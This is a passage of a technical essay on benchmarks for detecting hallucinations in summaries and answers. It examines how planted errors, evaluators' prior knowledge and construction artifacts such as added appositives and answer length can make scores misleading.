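GPT-4o's results suggest that few of the randomly drawn descriptions in FHSumBench are true by chance. It called 95% of the summaries containing them non-factual, and it would probably have recognised many of the true ones. Unless it often mistook true descriptions for false ones, no more than about 5% of these summaries can have a description that is true by chance. The high score also suggests that many of the false descriptions are easy to spot. For example, a random draw could describe a city as a singer, which a model could reject without the article or much knowledge of the city.

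Two places may share a name. Maine has a city called Belfast, so "Belfast, a city in America" correctly describes a real place. The phrase is false in the summary only because the article is about a different Belfast, so an evaluator needs the article to judge whether it is true.

The same ambiguity can cause the program to add the wrong description. If an article about the city in Maine said only "Belfast", a program that picked the better-known Wikidata item would add "a city of the United Kingdom" and label the result a factual hallucination, even though the statement would be false. Wikidata has descriptions partly to distinguish items that share a name, but they only help here if the procedure uses the article to choose the right item.

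A related difficulty is that descriptions of people change over time. The article about Goldsmith calls Boris Johnson the current mayor of London. A description written years later might call him a former prime minister, which is true today but was not true when the article appeared. Readers can't tell from the benchmark's label which date to use when judging the description.

**Readers may welcome the addition.** Most British readers would learn nothing new from "a city of the United Kingdom", but someone elsewhere might find it useful. Journalists make such additions too. The human summary of the mayoral story adds the year 2016, as the model's does.

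Here the label is correct by the benchmark's own definition, because the article doesn't support the phrase. But whether a score makes an evaluator good enough depends on what the summaries are for. A publisher that wants summaries free of false statements loses little if an evaluator passes true background. A hospital summarising a patient's records may want nothing that the records don't contain, even if it's true, so GPT-4o's 41% on factual hallucinations would matter far more to the hospital.

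**Clean summaries may contain hallucinations.** Qi and colleagues define a correct summary as both faithful and factual, but the program deletes only the non-factual words from XEnt summaries. True additions, which were about as common as false ones in those summaries, could therefore remain in a summary labelled clean. For example, the program would leave the title and first name in the Juncker summary because they are true. The benchmark could then count "European Commission President" as clean in one summary and "a city of the United Kingdom" as a hallucination in another.

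This may explain part of GPT-4o's poor score on the clean class, since an evaluator that applied the definition strictly would flag these summaries and be marked wrong. Deleting words can also leave a sentence incomplete. In an invented example, if Aberdeen were the wrong city in "A man has died in a crash in Aberdeen", deleting it would leave "A man has died in a crash in", and a judge might reasonably suspect an error. How much either problem lowers the score depends on how many of the clean summaries came from XEnt rather than FactCollect, whose summaries needed no deletions.

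### The "Benchmark Hacking" objection

Qi and colleagues themselves raise a further problem, which they call "Benchmark Hacking". An evaluator trained specifically for FHSumBench could overfit to the added descriptions (appositives) and score well without having learned to check summaries. They reply that they built the benchmark to assess evaluators, not to imitate the errors that summarisation models make.

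The reply works for Qi and colleagues' experiment, which used prompted models that had not been trained on the dataset. It is strongest for the comparison between true and false descriptions, because both classes have a phrase in the same position and a judge that reacted only to the presence of a phrase would treat them alike. GPT-4o treated them very differently, which supports their conclusion that the model's own knowledge affects how it judges faithfulness. A researcher could repeat the comparison on a newer model to see whether the problem persists.

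Comparisons with the clean class are less reliable, even for a model with no special training. An inserted phrase can interrupt a sentence awkwardly, and a judge might flag the summary for that reason alone. The comparison would be fairer if the clean summaries also contained inserted descriptions that the article supports.

The reply doesn't cover training, where a classifier could learn to look for the added phrase whatever the builders intended. The danger also grows with time for models not deliberately trained on the benchmark, because Qi and colleagues have put the data online, where it could enter the training text of later language models.

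The builders' reply that they weren't trying to imitate model output also doesn't justify using the scores to predict how many errors an evaluator will catch in practice. A score such as 95% on false descriptions applies only to random descriptions inserted after names.

Someone who needs that prediction would do better with errors that models made themselves. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines nine test sets in which people marked the hallucinated passages in language models' responses. The sets cover six tasks, including summarisation, translation and question answering. In some of them, GPT-5 retrieved the reference evidence, so an evaluator's score depends partly on whether that search found the relevant facts. These errors also become outdated as models improve. For example, one of the sets consists of biographies written by GPT-3.5, an older model than any of the three in Qi and colleagues'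 main results.

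## What planted errors can measure, and how prior knowledge interferes

Even if a test's labels are all correct, they don't show how an evaluator reached its answers. Planted errors help test builders investigate this in ways that natural errors rarely allow. But a swapped name often contradicts the evaluator's prior knowledge, so the evaluator can catch the error from memory without reading the source.

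### What the builder knows about each error

The builder knows which words are wrong and what they replaced, and can therefore test whether an evaluator can find the error and correct it. This is much harder to do by luck than answering yes or no correctly.

Each edited text also has an original that differs from it only in the edit. If an evaluator flags the edited version but not the original, it was probably responding to the edit. If it flags both, it may have been responding to something else in the passage, such as an unfamiliar topic. *FIDES* (2026), a method for making question-answering systems follow the passages they retrieve, relies on the same logic. When only one fact in the passage changes, a drop in accuracy can't be caused by retrieving the wrong passage.

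Builders can also choose the type of error and how subtle it is, and they can produce new examples after the old ones have leaked into training data. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) turned the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles into templates and generated ten versions of each with new names, dates and numbers. Rules keep each version coherent. For example, if a passage reports nine injured and five dead among fourteen casualties, the new numbers must also add up. Writing and checking the templates took about 200 hours, but producing new versions from them takes little work.

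New versions of a benchmark stop a model from reusing answers from its training data, but not from using facts about the subject that it learned there. A model trained on the true date of the first Moon landing, for example, can still use it to detect a new false date.

### HaluCheck

HaluCheck, the benchmark that Qiu and colleagues built, uses all of these advantages. To decide what to plant, they studied the errors language models make when describing people and other subjects. They split the descriptions into single claims, checked each claim against Wikipedia and counted how often each kind of name or number occurred in a false one. Numbers and dates had particularly high rates. These rates are a rough guide, because the count includes every name in a false claim, even if only one is wrong.

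They used these results to derive three kinds of text edit: attaching a fact to the wrong person or place, changing a number, and inventing a detail. Three language models made the edits, and an example entered the dataset only if all three scored its quality high enough.

HaluCheck has three parts:

- **Real subjects.** The evaluator reads a passage or an answer about something real, with or without planted errors. It gets no source document and has to compare the text with what it knows.
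- **Invented subjects.** The evaluator reads an encyclopedia-style description of something that doesn't exist.
- **Agents.** The evaluator reads the record of a language model carrying out a task in steps, with tools such as a search engine or a database. One step contains a planted error, and the later steps are consistent with it. In one example, a database returns an author ID of 5 and the agent reports 8. Here the evaluator has the evidence in front of it, so this part tests faithfulness.

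Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models that were available by May 2026. Evaluators could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. The table shows English results for four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Real subjects: accuracy | Real subjects: F1 for locating errors | Invented subjects: "uncertain" answers | Agents: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 73 | 93 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 43 | 92 | 72 |
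| Llama-3.3-70B | 64 | 25 | 58 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 25 | 2 | 67 |

Locating an error was much harder than detecting that a passage contained one. Checking answers against the exact position of each error showed that GPT-5.4's 71% was a less fair summary of its ability than it appeared.

The text and agent columns seem to measure different skills. Llama-3.3-70B was 21 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on real subjects but less than 2 points behind on agents, where knowing more facts helps less. The agent task was still difficult, and 11 of the 14 models scored 51% or less on the Chinese version, about what guessing would give.

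Other results suggest that the text score depends heavily on knowledge. Models that wrote more accurate descriptions of Chinese Wikipedia subjects were better at locating planted errors in Chinese text, with a correlation of 0.83. Web search improved the scores of five Qwen3 models, generally more than letting them reason first did.

Difficulty proved harder to control than position. Averaged across models, evaluators caught 87.5% of the "obvious" errors, 76.7% of the "moderate" ones and 81.6% of the "subtle" ones. The subtle examples may have been easier than intended because they can contain many errors. One passage about a popular song has five small changes and an invented magazine citation, and an evaluator can flag it by noticing any one of the six. HaluCheck's pairs often differ in more than one fact, which makes it harder to tell what an evaluator responded to.

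HaluCheck offers mixed evidence on whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Across the 14 models, accuracy on planted errors and accuracy on natural errors had a correlation of 0.95 for English text but only 0.17 for English agents.

### Reading the source or remembering the answer

An evaluator can legitimately rely on memory when it judges factuality without a source. When it judges faithfulness to a source, memory can interfere in two ways.

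Suppose an article dates a treaty to 1919 and a swap changes the date in the summary to 1931. An evaluator that learned the treaty's date in training can reject the summary without checking it against the article. The benchmark counts this as correct, but the same approach would not work for a treaty whose date the evaluator had not learned.

Now suppose the article itself gives the wrong year, 1931, and the summary gives the correct one, 1919. The summary contradicts its source, but an evaluator that relies on memory will pass it because the date is true. GPT-4o failed to flag true descriptions on FHSumBench, which was a milder case because those descriptions were missing from the article but didn't contradict it.

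*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) demonstrated this reliance on memory in a simpler task, where models had to say whether one sentence followed from another. It replaced the first sentence with a random one, so that the second no longer followed. Models were still more likely to answer that it did if they judged the second sentence to be true. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) found a similar weakness in answering questions from a passage. The performance of every model it tested dropped by between 9.7% and 29.9% when the passage contradicted the model's prior knowledge.

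### Judges that overrule the answer key

*Judging Against the Reference* separates checking from recall by changing the evidence as well as the text. A language model, the judge, grades answers to questions against a reference answer. The experimenters replaced each reference with another name, number or term, keeping only replacements that conflicted with the judge's prior knowledge. They then wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. Pairing each answer with each reference gives four combinations per question, and the judge should follow the reference in all of them.

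The table shows how often two of the 13 judges gave the correct verdict on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, when the replacement was a random entity of the same type.

| Reference | Answer | Correct verdict | Verdict from memory | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Accept | Accept | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| Original | Swapped | Reject | Reject | 98.5% | 97.1% |
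| Swapped | Original | Reject | Accept | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Swapped | Swapped | Accept | Reject | 26.8% | 98.7% |

An ordinary entity-swap benchmark contains only the first two combinations, because its builder edits the summary but not the article. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are less than 2 points apart on average on those two combinations but 36 points apart on the other two, so the usual design would have missed almost all of the difference.

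In the results of *Judging Against the Reference*, GPT-4o seems to have accepted an answer only if it matched both the reference and its own knowledge. When the reference had changed, GPT-4o rejected the original answer 91.7% of the time. It would have accepted that answer if it had gone by memory alone. This complicates the paper's conclusion that judges disregard the reference and rely on their own knowledge.

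Other judges failed differently. On random swaps in SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen-2.5-72B judged only 23% of cases correctly in the third combination and 47% in the fourth, which is closer to relying on memory. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small reasoning model, scored 24% and 93%, as if it accepted any answer that matched either the reference or its own knowledge. Used as a hallucination detector, a model that behaved like GPT-4o would wrongly flag faithful summaries of surprising articles, while one that behaved like Qwen-3-4B-think would miss summaries that are true but contradict their source.

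Further experiments suggest that prior knowledge causes the drop in accuracy. When the new reference was the judge's own answer to the question, accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. Judges did worse when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one. The drop was small on questions whose answers change quickly, where a model's prior knowledge is less reliable.

Instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its accuracy loss on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason first reduced the loss when the replacements were plausible but generally increased it when they were random. On SciQ, the loss with random replacements grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. In one case, the reference and the answer both gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge reasoned that the reference was wrong,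 named Shere Khan instead and rejected the answer.

A person might also suspect a mistake in an answer key that named Bing Russell, so random swaps probably exaggerate how often judges would overrule a plausible reference answer. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy in the fourth combination rose from 26.8% to 71.2%, which is still poor for a task that only requires recognizing that two answers agree.

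The problem is much smaller in at least one later model, GPT-5, which lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, with either random or plausible replacements. *Judging Against the Reference* finds that larger models are not reliably better, but the reasoning models in its tests often did better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points and its reasoning version lost 7.2.

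### Writers that correct their source

Models that write summaries can also favor their own knowledge over the source. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "harmful factuality hallucination" for cases where a model silently corrects an error in the source. In their example, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. A teacher who read only the summary would not learn that the student had made a mistake.

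Li and colleagues planted errors in 1,000 Wikipedia texts in two ways. The "hard" method asks a language model for a different entity of the same type. The "soft" method starts from the vector v, a list of numbers with which BERT represents a name, and adds random noise:

v̂ = v + α · δ, where δ ~ N(0, I)

The program then replaces the name with the word in BERT's vocabulary whose vector is closest in direction to v̂. A larger α adds more noise and allows a bigger change of meaning.

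Models then summarised the edited texts. For each planted error, a program checked whether the summary contained the replacement, the original name, both or neither. It counted a harmful correction when only the original name appeared.

GPT-4o made such corrections for 5.35% of the soft replacements and 2.11% of the hard ones. These figures look small mainly because summaries leave most names out. GPT-4o's summaries mentioned neither name in 83% of the soft cases and 78% of the hard ones. Among the cases where at least one name appeared, it had restored the original in

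5.35 / (5.35 + 10.66 + 0.65) = 32%

of the soft cases, where 10.66% is the share that kept only the replacement and 0.65% the share that mentioned both. The same calculation gives 10% for the hard cases. The soft method can replace a name of several words with a single word, so some of its errors may have looked like obvious slips that invited correction.

Models were more likely to correct replaced names that were central to the text. When Li and colleagues edited only names that also appeared in a model's summary of the original, GPT-4o corrected 20.51% of the soft replacements and 7.04% of the hard ones. Within the Llama family, larger models made more corrections, and GPT-4o made more than GPT-4o-mini. But o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest rate, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. Telling models to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and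 GPT-4.1.

Some apparent corrections may be copied from the text. Li and colleagues' account of repeated names suggests that the program may have changed only the first mention, so a summary could copy the original name from a later sentence without drawing on the model's knowledge. When they excluded repeated names, GPT-4o's correction rate for hard replacements in the first quarter of the texts fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. Copying may account for only part of the fall, because repeated names also tend to be the central ones, which models correct more often.

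*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, a newer paper, found a much weaker effect. When models turned supplied facts into text, false facts lowered their average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The facts concerned obscure Czech and Slovak topics, so the models may have had little prior knowledge that conflicted with them, whereas Li and colleagues used Wikipedia texts on many subjects.

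The size of the effect also depended on which language model gave the scores. Kimi K3 put the penalty at 0.05, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with human annotators, put it at 0.18. Even Kimi K3 scored true facts 0.35 points higher than the annotators did, but false facts only 0.16 points higher. That difference is large enough to account for its whole penalty, so an evaluator's preference for true statements can look like a fault in the models it evaluates.

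### A famous, an obscure and an invented name

A thought experiment shows how the choice of subject affects what a test can measure. Three articles each state a person's birthplace, and each article's summary names a different town from the one in its article. The first person is Marie Curie, the second is a real engineer whom only one local newspaper has mentioned, and the third is an invented person from a town that doesn't exist.

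If an article gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and a summary gives it as Vienna, an evaluator that flags the summary may have compared the two texts or relied on prior knowledge of her birthplace. The benchmark builder can separate these explanations by changing the birthplace in the article to Vienna. The evaluator should then flag a summary that gives Warsaw and pass one that gives Vienna. Getting both right would show that it can put the article above its prior knowledge.

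Memory is unlikely to help with the engineer, so catching this error is better evidence that the evaluator read the text. If an evaluator catches the ordinary swap for Curie but misses this one, it probably relied on memory for Curie. The weakness of this case is that the builder is guessing what was in the model's training data, and a large model may have been trained on the local newspaper too.

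When an article describes an invented person, an evaluator can't rely on memorized facts, so if it catches a planted error, it must have used the article or some clue in the edited wording. But this wouldn't show how it behaves when its memory contradicts the source. GPT-4o might notice when a summary replaces one invented town with another, yet still reject a summary that says Curie was born in Vienna when the article says the same.

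Without the article, an evaluator that flags the wrong town for Curie or the engineer has shown knowledge of the world. There is nothing to know about the invented person, so "uncertain" is a sensible answer. In HaluCheck's test of invented subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time and flagged all the other descriptions. It scored only 53% because "uncertain" earned half a point. Qwen3-8B scored 96% by flagging nearly everything, but its accuracy on real subjects was close to guessing. It may well have flagged the engineer's true biography too.

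Invented names also make passages somewhat harder for models to read. Tighidet and colleagues asked nine models the same questions about real Wikipedia passages and about versions with invented names and new numbers, after checking that the invented names didn't already exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% correctly on the real passages and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious passages matched the true answer from the original passage, so familiar material seems to help models in some way besides supplying the answer. A test built entirely on invented names may therefore slightly underestimate how well an evaluator reads ordinary news.

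Replacing only some of the details is risky. In the same experiment, accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered as the passages became fully fictitious. Mixed passages contain false statements about things the models still recognise. For example, if the builder invents a person but has them win a real prize in the wrong year, the evaluator's memory can interfere again.

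## Patterns that the construction leaves behind

Construction patterns lie in the edit itself, so an evaluator can use them without having learned anything about the subject, which it would need to do if it relied on memory. A pattern can reveal an error about an invented person as easily as one about Marie Curie. Patterns are therefore a second reason, besides memory, that a high score may not come from checking the text against the evidence.

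### What counts as a construction pattern

Probabilities make the definition of a construction pattern more exact. Let f stand for a feature, such as a description after a name, and let y = 1 mark a hallucinated example. The feature is a construction pattern if

P(y = 1 | f) > P(y = 1 | not f)

in the benchmark, while the two probabilities are about equal in the text that the evaluator will judge in use. If the inequality is reversed, the feature predicts the clean label and helps a classifier just as much. Many features predict the label in both places but much more strongly in the benchmark. In that case only the excess is due to the construction.

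A feature left by the construction may depend on the source article. For example, an evaluator that counts how many of a summary's words appear in the article uses the source, but it isn't checking facts if that count predicts the label only in edited text.

Contamination, a separate problem, occurs when a model's training text includes the test examples, so that the model can reproduce their labels. Benchmark builders can fix it by generating new examples with the same program, but the new examples will contain the same patterns. Correcting wrong labels doesn't remove the patterns either. Both edited Belfast summaries are labeled correctly, but a model can still tell from the added phrase that they were edited.

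A pattern left by the construction is hard to distinguish from a feature that also predicts hallucinations in natural text. Length can be such a feature. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and found that hallucinated answers averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.782, probably in part because a longer answer makes more claims, any of which may be wrong. An evaluator that flags long answers isn't checking facts, but its score should carry over to similar answers from similar models. It would fail on narrow questions with short answers, where length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. The mix of questions probably also inflates the overall AUROC, since open-ended questions may produce both longer answers and more errors.

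*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that the hallucinated answers of ordinary language models tend to be longer. It reports the same tendency in HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on request, and suggests that wordiness and hallucination are fundamentally related. HaluEval is weak evidence for that, because the length of its false answers may depend more on the request than on any tendency of models to ramble when they are wrong. Length may therefore be mostly a product of HaluEval's construction, even if it is a real sign of hallucination in ordinary model answers.

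### How training picks up a pattern

Researchers usually train a classifier by reducing its log loss. For each example the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A classifier that knows nothing gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Suppose that some feature matches the label in 90% of the examples. A classifier that looks only at this feature and gives a probability of 0.9 to the label it points to has an average loss of

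−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33

One simple feature halves the loss. To do the same by checking facts, the classifier would have to find the relevant sentence in an article of several hundred words, work out which names and pronouns refer to the same person, and compare the details. Doing only some of these steps helps little, so the classifier is likely to learn the simple feature first.

Learning the feature also leaves less training signal for learning anything else. Each example changes the classifier's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier currently gives the correct label. At the start, 1 − p is 0.5 for every example. Once the classifier has learned the feature, it is 0.1 for the nine examples in ten that fit, so each of them has a fifth of its original influence. For the tenth example, where the feature points to the wrong label, it is 0.9,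 and that example still pushes the classifier toward real checking. If the feature fits every example, almost no training signal remains to improve the classifier.

Research on misinformation detection, a related task, provides some evidence of this. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) concluded that trained detectors could learn shortcuts such as a text's sentiment, even without training on sentiment labels. Detectors based on large language models were robust to the shortcuts but performed poorly on the ordinary version of the task.

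Testing on held-back data exposes a classifier that has memorised individual examples, but not one that relies on a pattern, because the held-back examples contain the same pattern.

Testing a classifier on held-out examples from the procedure that built its training data can hide its dependence on copied sentences. In *A Close Examination of Factual Correctness Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, a Stanford student project, Zhang tested FactCCX, the version of Kryściński and colleagues' classifier that highlights suspicious words. FactCCX had a balanced accuracy of 97.4% on held-out examples from the original procedure, which used sentences copied from the articles. This fell to 73.2% when Zhang applied the same edits to sentences from human-written summaries of the same kind of news. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, since Zhang's annotators found no factual errors in these human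 summaries. Part of the drop may simply reflect that a paraphrase is harder to match to an article than a copied sentence.

The 97.4% is also suspicious because FactCCX often received only part of the article. Its input is limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the claim, and the rest is cut off. The articles average 664 words, so at least a fifth of a typical article is missing. Because the claims come from random sentences, roughly a fifth of them should have lost the sentence they came from. If FactCCX had guessed on those, its accuracy could hardly have exceeded 90%. This estimate is rough, since articles repeat information and vary in length, but it suggests that FactCCX recognised many of the edited claims without having the evidence in its input.

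### A catalogue by origin

The table lists the main patterns by the building step that causes them.

| Building step | Pattern | Rule that a classifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a description after a name | Hallucinated summaries contain an appositive, clean ones usually don't | Flag any description after a name |
| Swapping names of different types | A name doesn't fit its role, as in "Charlton coach Bordeaux" | Flag a place or club that speaks |
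| Swapping or negating words without regard to context | Improbable word sequences | Flag wording that is rare in this kind of text |
| Replacing one mention of a name | The new name clashes with the other mentions | Flag a passage whose names don't match |
| Back-translating only the clean text | Clean text reads like a translation | Pass anything that reads like a translation |
| Asking for an elaborated false answer, or keeping true ones short | Hallucinated text is longer | Flag long answers |
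| Using different writers for the two classes | One class has the style of the model that generated it | Flag that model's style |

A swap can leave improbable wording even when the replacement has the right type. Kryściński and colleagues replace possessive pronouns only with other possessives, which keeps the sentence grammatical. But their example contains "your estranged wife Mona Dotcom", and "your" is unusual in a news report outside a quotation.

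Negating sentences can change how often the word "not" appears. Suppose that 10 of 100 original sentences contain "not", and that a program reverses all 100 by adding or removing it. Then 90 of the edited sentences contain "not". A classifier that flagged every sentence with "not" as edited would flag 100 sentences and be right about 90 of them. A similar imbalance would arise in any collection where most of the original sentences are affirmative.

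Kryściński and colleagues randomly deleted and repeated words in training examples of both classes, so a doubled word such as "done done" doesn't reveal the label. If they had added this noise only to the inconsistent claims, it would have been one of the easiest patterns for a model to learn.

Replacing only one mention of a person's name can make a text contradict itself, as in this invented example: "Maria Keller won the race. Weber thanked her coach." Summarization models also sometimes confuse two people, so clashing names may partly be a valid sign of a natural error. The more often natural errors leave the correct name elsewhere in the text, the less this pattern is an artifact of the construction.

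**Translation style.** Translated text tends to have a recognisable style, which linguists call translationese. If a builder back-translates clean sentences to create paraphrases and leaves the hallucinated ones alone, that style predicts the clean label. FactCC's training data might seem to have this flaw, since back-translation is its only edit that is meant to preserve meaning. It doesn't, because the program also applies swaps and negations to the back-translated sentences. Zhang counts up to ten claims from one article sentence:

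- two consistent ones, the original and its back-translation
- eight inconsistent ones, made by applying four edits to each of those two

Half of each class is translated, so the translation style by itself says nothing about the label.

FactCCX nevertheless ranked back-translated claims below the corresponding originals in every category, whether or not their meaning had changed. Zhang suggests that it overfitted to translationese. Given how the training data was made, it seems more likely that the model learned to give lower scores to any claim worded differently from the article, as back-translated claims are. A claim copied from the article matches it word for word, apart from the random noise, and is always consistent. In a full set of ten claims, eight of the nine that aren't copies are inconsistent. That proportion must be lower in the finished data, where the classes are nearly equal,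 but it would still be about two in three if half of the consistent claims were copies.

A model that distrusts changed wording does well on copied sentences but badly on summaries that paraphrase, because faithful sentences in those summaries also differ from the article. Zhang's results fit this explanation. On sentences that summarisation models wrote, FactCCX was right more than 90% of the time when nearly all the wording came from the article, but only about 70% of the time when little of it did.

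**Length.** Hallucinated answers tend to be much longer than faithful ones in PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about financial reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of hallucinated and faithful answers. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. An evaluator could correctly label at least half of the faithful answers by length alone, without labeling any hallucinated answer as faithful.

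In the same figures, a quarter of the hallucinated answers have 55 words or fewer, and a quarter of the faithful ones have 55 or more. A rule that flags any answer above 55 words, without using the question or the report, would be right about three times in four on each class, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 75%.

The pattern remains even though the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote both the faithful and the false answers. The instructions probably matter more than the choice of model. Many faithful answers are short extracts from the report, whereas a model prompted to produce a false answer has to make something up and may elaborate.

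Not every surface feature helps separate hallucinated answers from faithful ones. In PHANTOM, 71.1% of the hallucinated answers contain a number, but so do 66.9% of the faithful ones. Overlap with the source is more informative. Chen, Zhu and Wang measured the share of three-word sequences in an answer that also occur in the report. The middle half of the hallucinated answers had shares between 0.24 and 0.45, while a quarter of the faithful answers were above 0.91 and a quarter were below 0.15. A classifier could fit the data by learning to flag the middle range, though this would make little sense as a way of checking facts.

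**The style of the generating model.** Planted answers can differ in wording from correct ones even when their length and grammar look reasonable. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) measured this with a score for how similar the two answers' words are, computed without a language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

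These results don't show that an evaluator could do as well from the style of one answer, because the similarity score needs the correct answer for comparison. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that many probes have the same advantage. In all four collections, the language model's prompt contains both answers, so the model's activations carry information about how the wording differs. Across these collections, the similarity score accounted for 81% of the variation in the AUROC of the detectors they tested. This correlation doesn't prove that any particular probe relied on wording, but it makes a high AUROC on these sets hard to interpret.

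### A rule that never reads the article

Added descriptions are simple enough that we can calculate how much a model could gain from exploiting a pattern. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes a benchmark like FHSumBench, which Qi and colleagues built by adding true and false descriptions. The assumed benchmark has 100 summaries in each of three classes: factual hallucination, non-factual hallucination and clean. Every hallucinated summary has an added description, and no clean one does.

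The rule looks only for a description after a name. If there is none, it answers "clean". If there is one, it flips a coin between the two kinds of hallucination. It gets all 100 clean summaries right, along with about 50 of each hallucinated class:

accuracy = (50 + 50 + 100) / 300 = 2/3

The F1 averaged over the three classes, or macro F1, is the same. For factual hallucinations, the rule gives that answer 100 times and is right 50 times, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The result for non-factual hallucinations is identical, and the F1 for clean summaries is 1:

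macro F1 = (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 2/3

Guessing among three equal classes would score 1/3. The rule doubles that without reading the article or knowing anything about the world.

Real summaries sometimes contain descriptions of their own, as in "Guy Luzon, the Charlton coach". If a share q of the clean summaries has one, the rule mistakes them for hallucinations and its accuracy becomes

accuracy = (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 − q) / 3 = (2 − q) / 3

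With q = 10%, accuracy falls to 0.63 and macro F1 to 0.64. If 40% of the clean summaries had a description, accuracy would be 0.53.

Qi and colleagues don't report how many of their clean summaries contain such phrases. The share may be higher among human-written summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) finds that people more often add outside information to give context, while language models more often make it up.

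The table compares the rule with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, two of the prompted judges that Qi and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, had the highest average of all the models and methods they tried. The figures are the percentage of each class labelled correctly, and the last column is their simple average. That average is comparable with the rule's accuracy on equally sized classes, but the published F1 scores aren't, because they appear to include an empty fourth class.

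| Evaluator | Factual | Non-factual | Clean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, no descriptions in clean summaries | 50 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| Rule, descriptions in 10% of clean summaries | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, plain judge | 19 | 97 | 82 | 66 |
| GPT-4o, plain judge | 41 | 95 | 51 | 62 |

The rule roughly ties with the best judge. It beats Qwen2.5-32B if at most about 2% of the clean summaries contain a description, and GPT-4o if fewer than about 14% do. FHSumBench's classes differ slightly in size. With their actual sizes and no descriptions in the clean summaries, the rule would classify 66% of all summaries correctly, while Qwen2.5-32B gets 63%.

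A trained classifier could do better than chance by using length. The true descriptions in FHSumBench average six words and the false ones four. Clean summaries average 20 words, compared with 29 for summaries with a true description and 27 for those with a false one. Without the added words, both kinds of summary with a description average 23, so they were already about three words longer than the clean ones. Longer summaries may have had more names for the program to add a description to.

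A classifier that combined the pattern with general knowledge would do even better. If it spotted every added description and could tell true ones from false ones 95% of the time, it would reach an accuracy of (0.95 + 0.95 + 1) / 3, or 97%, without ever comparing a summary with its article. So even a nearly perfect score on this benchmark would not establish that a trained evaluator can judge faithfulness.

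This is a risk, not an observed failure. The judges in the table hadn't been trained on FHSumBench, and GPT-4o's mistakes differ from those the rule would make. GPT-4o often accepted summaries with an inserted true description as clean, which the rule never does. It also found fault with about half of the clean summaries, nearly all of which the rule would pass. The calculation shows only that a classifier trained on such data would have an easy alternative to reading the article. Further tests would have to establish whether it used that alternative.

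### Swapped objects in image captions

The risk became real in a dataset of image captions, even though its builders had tried to prevent it. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) tested whether models that combine vision and language really connect the two. They took human-written captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced one noun in each with a related one, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". A model then had to decide whether a caption matched its photograph, just as it would check a summary against its article.

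Shekhar and colleagues knew that earlier datasets had let models succeed from language alone, and they took several precautions:

- The old and new nouns came from the same broad category, such as vehicles or animals.
- The program replaced a noun only if more than one caption of the photograph mentioned it, and never with an object that was labelled as present.
- Pairs of nouns used in the training set did not appear in the test set, so a model couldn't simply learn that "motorcycle" often replaces "bicycle".
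- From all the possible false captions for a photograph, the program kept the one that an existing captioning model found most probable.

The resulting dataset contained 297,268 pairs of a correct and a false caption. Shekhar and colleagues checked it with a "blind" model, a neural network that was given only the captions. It scored 55.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they concluded that language bias was minimal. The best model that was also given the photographs scored 64.1%. The majority vote of three people was correct 92.9% of the time.

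A year later, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) got a very different result in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*. They trained a small neural network on a bag of words for each caption, which records the words but not their order. Without any information about the photographs, the network scored 89.3%, less than four points below the human majority. Adding an ordinary numerical representation of the photograph lowered the score to 88.4%. Adding a count of the objects in the photograph raised it to 96.5%, so visual evidence helped in the right form, but most of the score was available without it.

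Madhyastha and colleagues then used a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's decision. The most important word for the text-only network was the swapped-in word in 96.6% of cases, so the network could usually locate the error without any information from the photograph. In the caption "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes", for example, the most important word was "ball".

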